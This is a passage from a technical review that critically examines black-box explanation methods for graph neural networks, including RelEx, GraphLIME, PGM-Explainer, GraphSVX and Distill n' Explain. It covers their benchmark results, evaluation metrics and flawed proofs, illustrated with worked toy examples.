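Even these numbers are hard to interpret without the result for an explanation that scores every edge zero. They also depend on the scale of the scores. A hard mask gives each reported edge a value near 1, so the scores predict that deleting two of them will lower a probability by about 2. A probability can fall by at most 1, so the squared error is about 1 or more. An average of 0.0884 is possible only if fewer than about 9% of the deletions hit two or more reported edges, or if Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores. If so few deletions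 hit multiple reported edges, the measure reveals little about edges that matter in combination, which were a reason for using a GNN as the surrogate.

### A model without gradients

RelEx achieved its best AUC when explaining a rule-based model, a hinge-loss Markov random field. Zhang and colleagues combined trees, grids and Barabási–Albert graphs into one dataset with three classes, and gave the model the classes of a random half of the nodes. GNNExplainer and the Saliency Map need gradients, so they couldn't be applied to this model. This supports the claim that RelEx works on a wider range of models.

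The soft mask's AUC was 0.708 ± 0.172, well above the 0.522 of Relational Anchors, and the hard mask's was 0.628 ± 0.102. How strongly this favors the soft mask over the hard one depends on what the spreads describe. If they are standard deviations over 100 explained nodes, the difference of 0.079 between the masks is about four standard errors, treating the two sets of scores as independent. If they come from five runs, it is less than one standard error. The masks' infidelities were 0.0310 and 0.0320, with spreads of 0.0267 and 0.0289, so this measure doesn't show that either mask is better.

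Zhang and colleagues suggest that the soft mask did better because the model gives links different degrees of importance, which a soft mask can represent. That's plausible, but AUC also gives partial credit to soft scores that rank edges well, while a hard mask gives many edges the same score.

The answer key doesn't match how this model works. The rules spread known classes along chains of up to three links, regardless of whether the nodes form a tree or a grid. The model labels a node "grid" because nearby nodes have that label, and it would do the same if they formed a ring. A faithful explanation would consist of the links through which the known labels reach the node. Those links mostly lie within the planted structure, which would explain an AUC above 0.5, but they needn't include all of it.

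### Rings of carbon

MUTAG contains 188 molecules, and researchers normally use it to train models that predict whether a whole molecule is mutagenic. Zhang and colleagues instead explained predictions for individual atoms, such as a carbon atom in a ring or a nitrogen atom in an NO₂ group. Their "right reasons" concern where each kind of atom occurs, so the model appears to have predicted each atom's type. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether RelEx can explain a prediction of mutagenicity.

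GNNExplainer had the lowest infidelity, at 0.05557, and RelEx with the hard mask was just behind at 0.05573. The results have no error bars, so the two are best treated as tied. The worst method, Relational Anchors, was only 8% above the best. A tie is a respectable result for RelEx because RelEx, unlike GNNExplainer, doesn't use gradients.

The other evidence from MUTAG is a set of pictures. For one carbon atom, the hard mask picked out the hexagonal ring that contains it, and the soft mask picked out two connected rings. For a nitrogen atom, every explainer except Relational Anchors found the NO₂ group.

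These explanations are plausible because they look right to a chemist, but a GNN may not have used the fact that the ring is closed. A graph convolutional network can't always tell rings of different sizes apart, so the model may have relied on the number of nearby bonds, and the bonds nearest to a carbon atom in a ring are mostly ring bonds. RelEx's L2,1 penalty also favours rings. Deleting one distant ring bond and rerunning the model would be a better test than looking at the picture, since the prediction should change if it depends on a closed ring.

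## What did independent tests find?

Two independent studies tested GraphLIME on much the same data and reached opposite conclusions. *Probing GNN Explainers* compared seven explainers and two random baselines, and concluded that surrogate methods, including GraphLIME, gave the most reliable explanations. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* compared six explainers and concluded that GraphLIME's lists of features were too short to be faithful to the model.

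Both studies used the citation networks Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, and a credit graph that links people with similar payment behaviour and has 13 features per person. One study measured unfaithfulness, which is how much the output changes when the target node keeps only what is in the explanation. The other measured RDT-Fidelity, which is how often the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is random.

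| Dataset | GraphLIME, unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Random features, unfaithfulness | Random edges, unfaithfulness | GraphLIME, RDT-Fidelity (higher is better) | Zorro-S, RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Pubmed | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Citeseer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Credit graph | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

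On Cora, GraphLIME came first in one study and tied for last in the other. It had the lowest unfaithfulness on Ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer science papers, scoring 0.260, compared with 0.431 for random edges. On CoraML, a version of Cora with 300 numerical features per paper, GraphLIME's RDT-Fidelity was only 0.20.

Zorro had the best RDT-Fidelity on CoraML, at 0.96, and scored 0.89 on Cora. But it chooses features and nodes specifically to maximise RDT-Fidelity, and three of the four people behind the privacy study had also designed Zorro. That makes Zorro's lead less impressive, though it doesn't explain why GraphLIME scored so badly.

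### What each test removes

The unfaithfulness test sets only the target's unlisted features to zero, while the RDT-Fidelity test randomises the unlisted features of both the target and its neighbours.

Suppose a model checks a paper and its nine neighbours for the words "reward", "policy" and "agent", and counts each word once for every paper that contains it. All ten papers contain all three words, so the count is 30, the maximum. The model's probability for Reinforcement Learning is the count divided by 30, and it predicts that topic if the probability is at least 1/2. When the test randomises a word, each paper has a 10% chance of containing it.

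| Explanation | Unfaithfulness | RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "table", which the model ignores | 0.14 | 0% |
| "reward" | 0.09 | 4% |
| "reward", "policy" and "agent" | 0 | 100% |

The unfaithfulness test gives nearly the same score to the irrelevant word and a relevant one, because the nine neighbours are enough to support the prediction. RDT-Fidelity is close to zero for both, even though the model uses the word "reward". A method that reports a few correct words could therefore do well on one test and fail the other.

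Something like this probably happened on Cora, where even random lists of words changed the output by only 0.002 on a scale that goes up to 1.41. GraphLIME's score of 0.001 is therefore very little evidence of how good its explanations are.

The unfaithfulness scores are also based on noisy copies of the target node. The definition specifies tiny changes, but the experiments added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature with probability 0.1. On Cora, this alters about 143 features of a paper that has only about 18 nonzero word features, so most of the nodes in the test are unlike any real paper.

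### Random edges are the wrong baseline for a list of words

GraphLIME did worse than random edges on the credit graph, but the two results are not directly comparable because the test removes different things in each case. When an explanation consists of edges, the test keeps all of the target's features and drops three quarters of its links. When an explanation consists of features, as GraphLIME's does, the test keeps all of the links and drops about three quarters of the features.

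The average person in the credit graph has 96 neighbours, so keeping a random quarter of the edges leaves about 24. If the model averages over neighbours, the average of 24 people will usually be close to the average of 96. The average paper in Ogbn-arxiv has 14 links, and keeping a random quarter leaves three or four, so random edges should do worse there regardless of how well GraphLIME performs.

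Random features are a fairer comparison, and GraphLIME beat them on all eight node classification datasets in *Probing GNN Explainers*. It also beat both gradient methods that score features. The clearest result is on Ogbn-arxiv, where GraphLIME scored 0.260 and random features scored 0.529 (lower is better). On the credit graph, which has two classes, the scores mean that GraphLIME's lists changed the predicted probability by about 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 6.9 for random lists.

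In the paper's tables, random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on only one of the eight datasets, a graph of defendants released on bail, although according to its text they had the lowest on most. GraphLIME had the lowest on five, though on four of those it led by just 0.001 or 0.002.

### How long were the lists?

According to *Probing GNN Explainers*, every explanation kept the top 25% of features, which is 358 words on Cora. HSIC Lasso gives most words a coefficient of exactly zero, so GraphLIME rarely has that many to report. The privacy study measured the entropy of GraphLIME's Cora explanations as 0.88, equivalent to $e^{0.88} \approx 2.4$ equally weighted words.

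Nearly all of the 358 places would then go to words with a coefficient of zero, and the paper doesn't specify how these words were chosen. If the choice was arbitrary, most of the words scored had no role in GraphLIME's explanation. If the places were left empty, the test scored only two or three words. The test may instead have kept every word whose coefficient was at least as large as the 358th largest. Since that coefficient is zero, this rule would keep all 1,433 words and give GraphLIME a perfect score without ruling out any of them.

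The paper's instability scores offer a clue. They measure the distance between the explanations of a node and of a slightly altered copy. For lists of features, this appears to be the share of features that are on one list but not the other. Two random lists that each contain a quarter of the features should differ in

$$2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$$

of them, and random features scored exactly 0.375 on Ogbn-arxiv. On Pubmed, however, random features scored 0.180, which fits lists that contain a tenth of the features. Two such lists can differ in at most 20% of the features, yet GraphLIME scored 0.440. Its lists on Pubmed must have been longer than the random ones, at least some of the time.

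Longer lists make it easier to get a low unfaithfulness score, so GraphLIME's small leads on the citation networks with sparse word features may be an artefact of list length. The Ogbn-arxiv result is more credible because the papers in that dataset have 128 numerical features, the gap is large, and GraphLIME's instability there is consistent with lists of the intended length.

### Too short, or wrong?

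*Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* gives a plausible explanation for GraphLIME's low RDT-Fidelity. HSIC Lasso tends to select very few features when it is used to find those that best predict a label across a whole dataset. This is useful for feature selection, but so few features may not be enough to preserve the prediction for one node.

The scores don't show whether GraphLIME's few features were the right ones. The study also tested a method called Grad-I, which multiplies each feature by the model's gradient. Its Cora explanations were much longer than GraphLIME's, equivalent to about 54 equally weighted words. Yet the two methods got almost the same RDT-Fidelity on all six datasets:

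| Dataset | GraphLIME | Grad-I |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CoraML | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Pubmed | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Credit graph | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Two such different methods are unlikely to be equally faithful everywhere. Their scores are most likely similar because both are close to what an empty explanation would get. GraphLIME's explanations on Bitcoin, a network of trading accounts, contained little more than one feature out of eight, despite the respectable-looking score of 0.82. A score for an empty explanation would settle the matter, but the study doesn't give one.

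The size of the mask values could also affect GraphLIME's score. RDT-Fidelity mixes each feature's real value with a random one in proportion to the mask. If GraphLIME's coefficients served directly as mask values, a listed word with a coefficient of 0.1 would keep only 10% of its real value. GraphLIME would then score lower because of the scale of its coefficients. Rescaling each list so that its largest value is 1 would remove this problem.

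The privacy study is good evidence that GraphLIME's output, used as it stands, doesn't preserve predictions, but weak evidence that GraphLIME picks the wrong features. A better test of its feature choices would compare its lists with random lists of the same length and scale.

### Do the lists stay the same?

On the credit graph, GraphLIME's instability was 0.225, compared with 0.426 for random features. The random score is consistent with lists of four features out of 13. If so, a small change to a person's data replaced about 1.5 of GraphLIME's four features, while random lists would differ in about 2.8. On Ogbn-arxiv, GraphLIME's instability was 0.374, which matched the score for random features. If its lists contained 32 of the 128 features, about 24 of the 32 changed.

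GraphLIME's stability varied just as much across the other datasets. It was the most stable of the nine methods on Cora (0.052), Citeseer (0.048) and a graph of German bank customers (0.096), but on Pubmed it was less stable than random features. It is therefore hard to call GraphLIME stable or unstable in general.

Pooling a whole neighbourhood should make GraphLIME stable, since the test alters only one node in it.

 

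On Cora, though, the low score may come from padding. If the program always fills out each list with the same zero-weight words, two lists look nearly identical even when the few words GraphLIME selected are completely different.

The privacy study's main experiment, which tested whether a graph's hidden links can be inferred from the similarity of two nodes' explanations, gives a reason to suspect this. On Cora, the papers' own words gave an AUC of 0.799 and gradient explanations gave 0.984, but GraphLIME's explanations gave only 0.505, close to chance. Linked papers share much of their neighbourhood, so GraphLIME should give them similar lists, but apparently it seldom did. Links were easier to detect from GraphLIME's explanations on Citeseer (0.703) and the credit graph (0.765).

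This may be partly a weakness of feature explanations in general. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that the feature explanations it tested were closer in stability to random ones than node explanations were.

### A stability bound with a gap in its proof

*Probing GNN Explainers* also offers a theorem that limits how much noise can change GraphLIME's coefficients. The proof drops the penalty $\lambda$, sets the derivative of the HSIC Lasso objective to zero, and arrives at

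$$\beta_k K^{(k)} = L - \sum_{j \neq k} \beta_j K^{(j)}$$

It then multiplies both sides by the inverse of $K^{(k)}$, the Gram matrix of feature $k$, to isolate the coefficient $\beta_k$. The bound depends on this inverse.

The theorem is about centred Gram matrices, which never have an inverse. Every row of a centred matrix sums to zero, so multiplying the matrix by a column of ones gives a column of zeros, and no inverse can turn those zeros back into ones.

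The proof relies on the diagonal entries all being 1 to justify the inverse. They are all 1 only before centring, and even then that doesn't guarantee an inverse. Every feature in Cora is binary, and a binary feature produces at most two different rows, so its Gram matrix has a rank of at most two and no inverse for three or more nodes.

There is an earlier problem too. The objective is a single number, so its derivative with respect to $\beta_k$ should give an equation between numbers:

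$$\sum_j \beta_j\, \mathrm{tr}\left(K^{(j)}K^{(k)}\right) = \mathrm{tr}\left(L K^{(k)}\right)$$

The proof leaves out the traces. Its "solution" for $\beta_k$ is therefore a matrix, although a coefficient is a number.

A small amount of noise can move a whole coefficient from one feature to another. Suppose "reward" matches the output perfectly and "policy" matches it except for a little noise. With a penalty of 0.1, HSIC Lasso gives "reward" a coefficient of 0.9 and "policy" zero. If the noise affects "reward" instead, the coefficients swap, however small the noise is.

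The paper uses the same argument to bound GraphLIME's counterfactual fairness, so that bound has the same gap. The measured instability scores don't depend on either theorem, because they come from running GraphLIME twice and comparing the results. The paper reports that no value measured on the German credit data exceeded its bounds, but agreement on one dataset doesn't fill the gap in the proof.

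A separate bound on GraphLIME's unfaithfulness is a constant, which depends on the model's weights, multiplied by the norm of the target node's features that the explanation leaves out. If a Cora paper has 18 words and the explanation lists five of them, the other 13 have a norm of $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$. The bound is the same for any five of the paper's words, so it can't help anyone choose between such lists.

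### Fairness

A model's explanations should reveal whether it treats people differently because of their gender, race or age. *Probing GNN Explainers* tested whether they do, using the credit graph, the graph of German bank customers and the graph of defendants.

One measure, counterfactual fairness mismatch, is how much an explanation changes when a person's sensitive feature is flipped. GraphLIME scored 0.063, 0.063 and 0.072 on the three graphs. Only GraphMASK, which learns which edges a model does not need, had a lower mismatch on each.

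These scores are less reassuring than they look because they measure only how much the explanation changes. By the paper's definition, an explanation should change if the prediction changes and stay the same if it doesn't. An explainer that gave everyone the same list would therefore get a perfect score of zero, even for a model that discriminates. GraphLIME also has a built-in advantage, because flipping one person's age changes only one row of a dataset that also contains that person's neighbours and their neighbours.

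The other measure, group fairness mismatch, is how much the gap between two groups changes when the model has only the features in the explanation. Suppose a model approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, but 60% and 52% with only those features. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the mismatch is 12 points, or 0.12. GraphLIME's mismatch was 0.018 on the credit graph, 0.114 for the bank customers and 0.107 for the defendants. It did better than random features on all three graphs and worse than random edges.

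That is the same order as for unfaithfulness, and the two measures correlated at 0.87 across methods and datasets. An explanation that barely changes the predictions can't change the gap between groups much. The group scores therefore add little to the unfaithfulness scores, and the comparison with random edges is as lopsided as before.

### A 2026 benchmark

GraphLIME still appears in new comparisons. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, from July 2026, introduces an explainer called SeeExplainer and tests it against GraphLIME and five others. The tests cover ten datasets and two kinds of GNN. The score is $\mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$, which simplifies to

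$$\phi(S) - \phi(G \setminus S)$$

where $\phi$ is the model's output for the correct class, $S$ is the explanation and $G \setminus S$ is the rest of the graph. A negative score means that the model finds more support for the class in what the explanation left out.

SeeExplainer won all 20 comparisons. GraphLIME came second in four, including both on the MUTAG molecules, where it scored 41.3% and 38.9%. It scored below zero in eight. It averaged about 16% for one kind of GNN and 9% for the other, compared with 9% and 8% for GNNExplainer.

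These results may not be for GraphLIME as Huang and colleagues designed it. All ten datasets involve classifying whole graphs, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* pointed out that GraphLIME can't directly explain such classifications. The 2026 paper doesn't describe how it adapted the method. It also describes GraphLIME as perturbing nodes to find the important ones, but the original method identifies important features without perturbing anything. *Probing GNN Explainers* left GraphLIME out of its test on whole graphs.

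The benchmark reports excellent stability for GraphLIME, but stability here means only that an explainer's fidelity hardly changes whether explanations leave out 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the graph. An explainer that is equally bad at every size therefore counts as stable. On BZR, a set of molecules, GraphLIME's fidelity for one GNN was −2.1%, with a variation of only 0.4 points. SeeExplainer's variation was practically zero because it has no setting for the size of an explanation.

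*Zorro* has a third definition, under which an explanation is stable if randomising the rest of the input has a consistent effect on the prediction:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}}$$

Here Var is the variance of a score that is 1 when the explanation preserves the prediction and 0 when it doesn't. An explanation that preserves the prediction half the time has a stability of 0.80. One that preserves it 19% of the time has a stability of 0.87, and one that never preserves it has a perfect 1. A claim that GraphLIME is "stable" therefore means little without the definition. The paper recognises that consistent failure scores well, and combines stability with a requirement that the explanation usually preserves the prediction.

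### RelEx

A limited search found no independent tests of RelEx, though some may exist. RelEx is absent from the comparisons discussed above and from *BAGEL*, a benchmark that covers nine explainers and four kinds of GNN.

The evidence for RelEx therefore comes from Zhang and colleagues' own tests, whose results include a rough tie with GNNExplainer on infidelity. They didn't report a random baseline. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, GNNExplainer's unfaithfulness was within 0.003 of that of random edges on all eight node classification datasets, so matching GNNExplainer is not, by itself, evidence that RelEx beats chance. RelEx might still do better than GNNExplainer on those datasets, since infidelity and unfaithfulness are different measures.

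*BAGEL* includes a test that would suit RelEx. It takes nodes that a GNN misclassifies, links them to training nodes with the correct label, and retrains the GNN. If the GNN now classifies a node correctly, the added links, called decoys, probably caused the change, and a faithful explainer should report them. Suppose a node has four decoys among its 20 edges, and an explainer reports five edges, three of which are decoys. Its precision is 60% and its recall 75%, whereas five random edges would include one decoy on average. Unlike with a planted grid or tree, there is some evidence that the model uses the decoys, because its prediction changed after they were added.

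## Do other explainers that see only inputs and outputs do better?

Several newer explainers address weaknesses of GraphLIME and RelEx while using only a model's inputs and outputs. Some of the improvements hold up in cases small enough to work out by hand. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because a formula that ignores the model beats every explainer in one widely used comparison.

### Finding nodes instead of words

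StGraphLIME, Toyokuni and Yamada's extension of GraphLIME, selects nodes as its explanation by applying HSIC Lasso to copies of a graph with random nodes removed. It needs to query the model but doesn't need access to its gradients.

In one test, each graph had two joined parts, each either a ring or a wheel (a ring with a hub). A GNN learned to detect whether the graph had at least one hub. In a graph with two wheels, either hub is enough, so a search for the smallest sufficient explanation, like RelEx's, would stop at one of them.

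StGraphLIME can find both hubs. Suppose such a graph has 20 nodes and each copy lacks four of them. About 3.2% of the copies, or six out of 200, lack both hubs. If the model outputs 0 for those copies and 1 for the rest, each hub's relevance (normalised HSIC) is about 0.13, and every other node's is close to zero. In the experiment, the two hubs ranked first and second in 81% of graphs. This never happened with GNNExplainer or SubgraphX. SubgraphX searches for a connected piece of the graph, so it can't return two separate hubs on their own.

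Toyokuni and Yamada also tried two penalties that take account of structure. With $\beta_v$ for the coefficient of node $v$, they are

$$\lambda \sum_{\pi} \lVert \beta_\pi \rVert_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \sum_v \beta_v + \mu \sum_{(u,v) \in E} |\beta_u - \beta_v|$$

The group penalty, on the left, selects or drops whole groups $\pi$ of nodes, such as the rings of a molecule. The fused penalty, on the right, pushes linked nodes towards equal coefficients, so clusters can form without anyone defining them. On the two-hub test, the group version scored 83% and the fused version 75%, against 81% for the plain Lasso penalty. The improvement over GNNExplainer therefore seems to come from the altered copies and HSIC Lasso, with the structural penalties adding little.

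The method needs many more copies on a large graph. If each copy is missing four of 100 nodes, there is a 78% chance that none of 200 copies lacks both hubs, and the hubs then look irrelevant. Toyokuni and Yamada also tuned the penalties on graphs whose hubs they already knew, and the best $\lambda$ ranged from $10^{-8}$ to 1. Someone explaining a real model doesn't know which nodes matter, so they can't tune the penalties this way. SubgraphX did better than this method on the MUTAG molecules.

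### Testing nodes in combination

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) tries to capture effects that depend on several nodes at once. It may query the model any number of times but may not use its gradients. It picks random nodes around the target, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and runs the model. For each node, it records whether the features changed and whether the model's prediction for that node changed.

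After several hundred runs, the method uses statistical tests to discard the nodes whose records are independent of the target's. It then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which, with a probability for each combination. Unlike a list of importance scores, the network can express conditional probabilities. In Vu and Thai's example, the target has a 47.2% probability of getting its predicted class with no information about the other nodes, and 65.8% given the record of one particular node.

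The Bayesian network can represent combinations, but the tests that choose its nodes compare only two nodes at a time. Suppose the prediction changes only when exactly one of two neighbours has its features replaced. If the method replaces each neighbour's features half the time, the prediction changes in half the runs whether or not a given neighbour's features are replaced. The tests therefore detect no dependence between either neighbour and the prediction, and can discard both neighbours.

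Vu and Thai prove that the tests keep every relevant node, but they assume a "perfect map", a Bayesian network that matches all the dependences in the data exactly. No such network exists for this example. Replacing features 20% of the time would avoid the problem, because the prediction would then change in 80% of the runs that altered the first neighbour and in 20% of the runs that didn't.

In the published results, PGM-Explainer does much better than GNNExplainer. On a synthetic dataset where a node's class depends jointly on several others, PGM-Explainer found 95.3% of the planted nodes and GNNExplainer found 61.2%. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of traders who rate one another, 87.3% of the top three accounts in PGM-Explainer's explanations were correct, compared with 37.5% for GNNExplainer. An account counted as correct if it had rated the target positively.

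A second test did not confirm the Bitcoin result. *Distill n' Explain* reports 86.3% for GNNExplainer under nearly the same conditions. It also points out that the GNN had three layers, while the original test let explainers choose only from direct neighbours. When explainers could choose from all nodes within three steps, PGM-Explainer fell to 67.0% and GNNExplainer to 80.1%.

### Dividing the credit between words and nodes

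Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, score the target's words and the surrounding nodes together, using Shapley values from game theory. The words and nodes are "players" who join a team in random order, and a player's score is the average change in the output when it joins. For $n$ players and a model output $v(S)$ when only the players in $S$ are present, the score of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right)$$

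GraphSVX estimates these values from queries. It removes a node by cutting the node's links, and removes a word by setting the target's value for that word to the dataset average. It then fits a weighted linear model to the outputs and uses the coefficients as the scores.

This corrects two of GraphLIME's mistakes. In the earlier case where the model used "policy" and "agent" but GraphLIME reported "reward", the Shapley value of "reward" is zero, since changing it never changes the output. Paper P's output depended on the word "neuron" in its neighbours Q and R, so Q and R get 1/2 each and P's own word "table" gets zero. GraphSVX still can't show that "neuron" was the word that mattered, because it changes words only in the target. Duval and Malliaros describe a variant that changes a word throughout the neighbourhood, but it no longer scores nodes.

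Shapley values also don't show how players combine. Suppose a paper has two links. Each link gets 1/2 whether the model outputs 1 when at least one is present or only when both are. If the model outputs 1 when exactly one is present, both links get zero, although deleting either would change the output.

An interaction score can tell these rules apart. For links a and b, it is

$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

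which equals −1, 1 and −2 for the three rules in turn. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) computes both kinds of score. It trains a surrogate on a small number of queries and then calculates the scores from the surrogate exactly, so their accuracy depends on how well the surrogate copies the model, as in RelEx.

Duval and Malliaros's proof that GraphSVX recovers the Shapley values assumes that the model is linear and the features are independent. GraphSVX also introduces error by saving queries: it tests combinations of words with every other node removed, and combinations of nodes with every word in place. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a paper and its only neighbour both contain "reward". With the neighbour removed, the paper's own word makes no difference, so GraphSVX gives the word zero and the neighbour all the credit, although their true Shapley values are 1/2 each.

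A limited number of queries also causes what *QGShap* (2025) describes as undersampling of mid-sized groups. GraphSVX tries the smallest and largest groups first. With 20 neighbours and 1,000 queries, it never reaches groups of four to 16. Suppose the model outputs 1 if at least five of ten particular neighbours are present and ignores the other ten. Every group of up to three then gives 0 and every group of 17 or more gives 1, so all 20 neighbours get a score of about 0.05. The correct scores are 0.1 for each of the ten relevant neighbours and 0 for the others.

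According to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), GNNShap avoids this by sampling every group size equally often. It also scores edges, so its task is closer to RelEx's. *QGShap* uses quantum acceleration to calculate exact values and reports better explanations than existing methods on synthetic graphs.

The main evidence for GraphSVX on real data is a noise test like Huang and colleagues'. Duval and Malliaros added 20% more features to Cora and Pubmed, all of them noise, and GraphSVX's explanations contained almost none. They had similar success with noisy nodes. To check that the model ignored these nodes, they measured the average weight its attention layers gave them, which was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for ordinary nodes. But 0.11 is almost three quarters of 0.15, so the model may well have used the noisy nodes, in which case a faithful explainer should sometimes report them.

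### A surrogate that people can read

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates* (Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau, 2023) uses a linear surrogate that depends on only a few nodes, which are the explanation. RelEx's surrogate, by contrast, is an unreadable GNN. The paper's method, ILS, adds random noise to the features of all the nodes but leaves the links unchanged. It then queries the model being explained and picks the nodes whose noise best accounts for the changes in the output.

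ILS works best when there are few features. On Cora, each node is a paper with 1,433 word features, each with its own noise. With 1,433 queries or fewer, the noise in any single paper can fit any set of outputs perfectly, so ILS can't tell which papers are more relevant.

When the noise is small, ILS in effect estimates a gradient from the outputs. Heidari and colleagues also tested a simpler way to estimate it, which nudges one node's features at a time and measures how much the output changes. This takes one query per node, plus one for the original graph. It beat ILS on three of six synthetic datasets and lost on the other three. Like the gradient itself, both methods are weak where the output has levelled off.

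When the GNN had to tell graphs containing a house from graphs containing a wheel, ILS found only 44% of the planted nodes. It found 59% when it could add noise to the GNN's second hidden layer, which requires access to the model's internals. *FSX* (2026) criticizes black-box methods more broadly for lacking access to a GNN's internal reasoning. In principle, outputs are enough to establish which changes to the input alter a prediction. But here ILS never changed the links that distinguish a house from a wheel, and adding noise to the hidden layer may have worked better because that layer already encoded the structure.

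### A bound on the surrogate's error

*Distill n' Explain* addresses the risk that the surrogate behaves differently from the model. Its method, DnX, trains one surrogate for the whole graph, using the model's predictions for all the nodes. A saved list of predicted probabilities is therefore enough, as with GraphLIME. The surrogate is a GNN without the nonlinear steps between layers:

$$g(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\tilde{A}^L X \Theta\right)$$

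The matrix $\tilde{A}^L$ averages over neighbours $L$ times and $\Theta$ holds the trained weights. Before the softmax, the class scores $Z_i$ of node $i$ are a sum of contributions from individual nodes. A faster version, FastDnX, reads the explanation directly from this sum. Leaving out a constant term, the score of node $j$ is

$$\tilde{A}^L_{ij}\, X_j \Theta\, Z_i^\top$$

The two-round toy network of papers A to D is linear until its final comparison, so such a surrogate can copy it. A's final numbers are 4/9 for "reward" and 5/9 for "neuron". In these numbers, A's own word has a weight of 1/3, and the words of B, C and D have a weight of 2/9 each. FastDnX gives A a score of 15/81, D 10/81, and B and C 8/81 each. It correctly ranks D second, even though D has no link to A. But B and C also get positive scores, although they support the other topic. Subtracting one topic's score from the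 other's would fix this, giving 1/3 for A, 2/9 for D and −2/9 each for B and C.

Because the surrogate is linear, one could also split each node's contribution by word to show which word mattered and which node it belonged to. The published method only gives contributions for whole nodes, and neither GraphLIME nor RelEx pairs words with nodes in this way.

The bound limits an explanation's unfaithfulness $U$, the measure from *Probing GNN Explainers*, averaged over node $u$'s computation graph and noisy copies of it:

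$$U \leq \gamma \left\lVert \Delta \tilde{A}^L_u \right\rVert_2 + 2\alpha$$

Here $\Delta\tilde{A}^L_u$ is how much the explanation changes the weights that the surrogate gives to the surrounding nodes, $\gamma$ depends on $\Theta$ and the features, and $\alpha$ is the largest distance between the outputs of the model $f$ and the surrogate $g$. The proof replaces $f$ with $g$ on the full graph, which changes the output by at most $\alpha$. It then applies the explanation to $g$, which changes the output by at most the first term, and switches back to $f$, which changes it by at most another $\alpha$.

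The theorem covers noise in the features but not changes to the links. More importantly, $\alpha$ has to hold on the noisy and masked graphs too, whereas DnX trains its surrogate only on the original graph. The paper reports that the surrogate agreed with a graph convolutional network on 87% to almost 100% of labels, but this was measured on the original graph and doesn't give a value for $\alpha$.

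The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. A Cora paper with 18 words has a feature norm of about 4.2, so if $\Theta$ has a norm of 1, $\gamma$ is at least 4.2. If an explanation drops two nodes with weights of 2/9 each, the bound is then at least 1.33 before adding $2\alpha$. This is so close to the maximum of 1.41 that the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though the explanation may be good.

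DnX is clearly faster than RelEx. Training its one surrogate took 32 seconds or less on each of the eight datasets for which the paper gives times with a graph convolutional network, and FastDnX was up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer. The main limitation of DnX is the simplicity of its surrogate. According to the paper, the method is unlikely to work well on predictions about whole graphs, where linear GNNs perform poorly.

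### A formula that beats the explainers

*Distill n' Explain* and Heidari and colleagues used the same six synthetic datasets, each a large graph with small planted patterns. The scores are the percentage of planted nodes that each explainer found for a graph convolutional network:

| Explainer | BA-House | BA-Community | BA-Grids | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grids | BA-Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
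| GNNExplainer | 77.5 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| PGM-Explainer | 97.9 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| FastDnX | 99.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 99.8 |
| ILS | 98.7 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 99.7 |
| One nudge per node | 99.5 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| Formula without the model | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.9 |

The formula in the last row, from *Distill n' Explain*, gives node $j$ a score of $\tilde{A}^3_{ij}$, which depends only on the routes of up to three steps between $i$ and $j$ and on how many links the nodes along them have. The formula would give the same explanations for an untrained GNN, yet it has the best result in every column. *Distill n' Explain* observes that planted nodes mostly differ from the rest of the graph in their number of links, so an explainer can find them without learning anything about the model.

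These scores can also be high when the surrogate is a poor copy of the GNN. On BA-Community, the surrogate agreed with the GNN on only 86.6% of labels, its lowest figure, but FastDnX still found 95.4% of the planted nodes. The surrogate often confused one position in a pattern with another but rarely a planted node with an ordinary one, which was enough to score well on this test.

Tests that run the model also leave the question open, though they should be more informative. When *Distill n' Explain* kept only half of each neighbourhood on Cora, the GNN's accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points for any of five explainers. The paper gives no random baseline, and on such a homophilous network a random half might do as well. Some of its synthetic results also don't fit its own definition of the score. By that definition, GNNExplainer's −0.81 on Tree-Cycles would mean that accuracy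 rose by 81 percentage points, which is impossible because the model was already 97.8% accurate.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) notes that comparisons of GNN explainers give mixed results and that many explainers struggle with more complex models. The paper recommends more theoretical analysis and shows that a simple rule based on the signs of the edge gradients approximates GNNExplainer under some conditions.

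### A surrogate for weighted graphs

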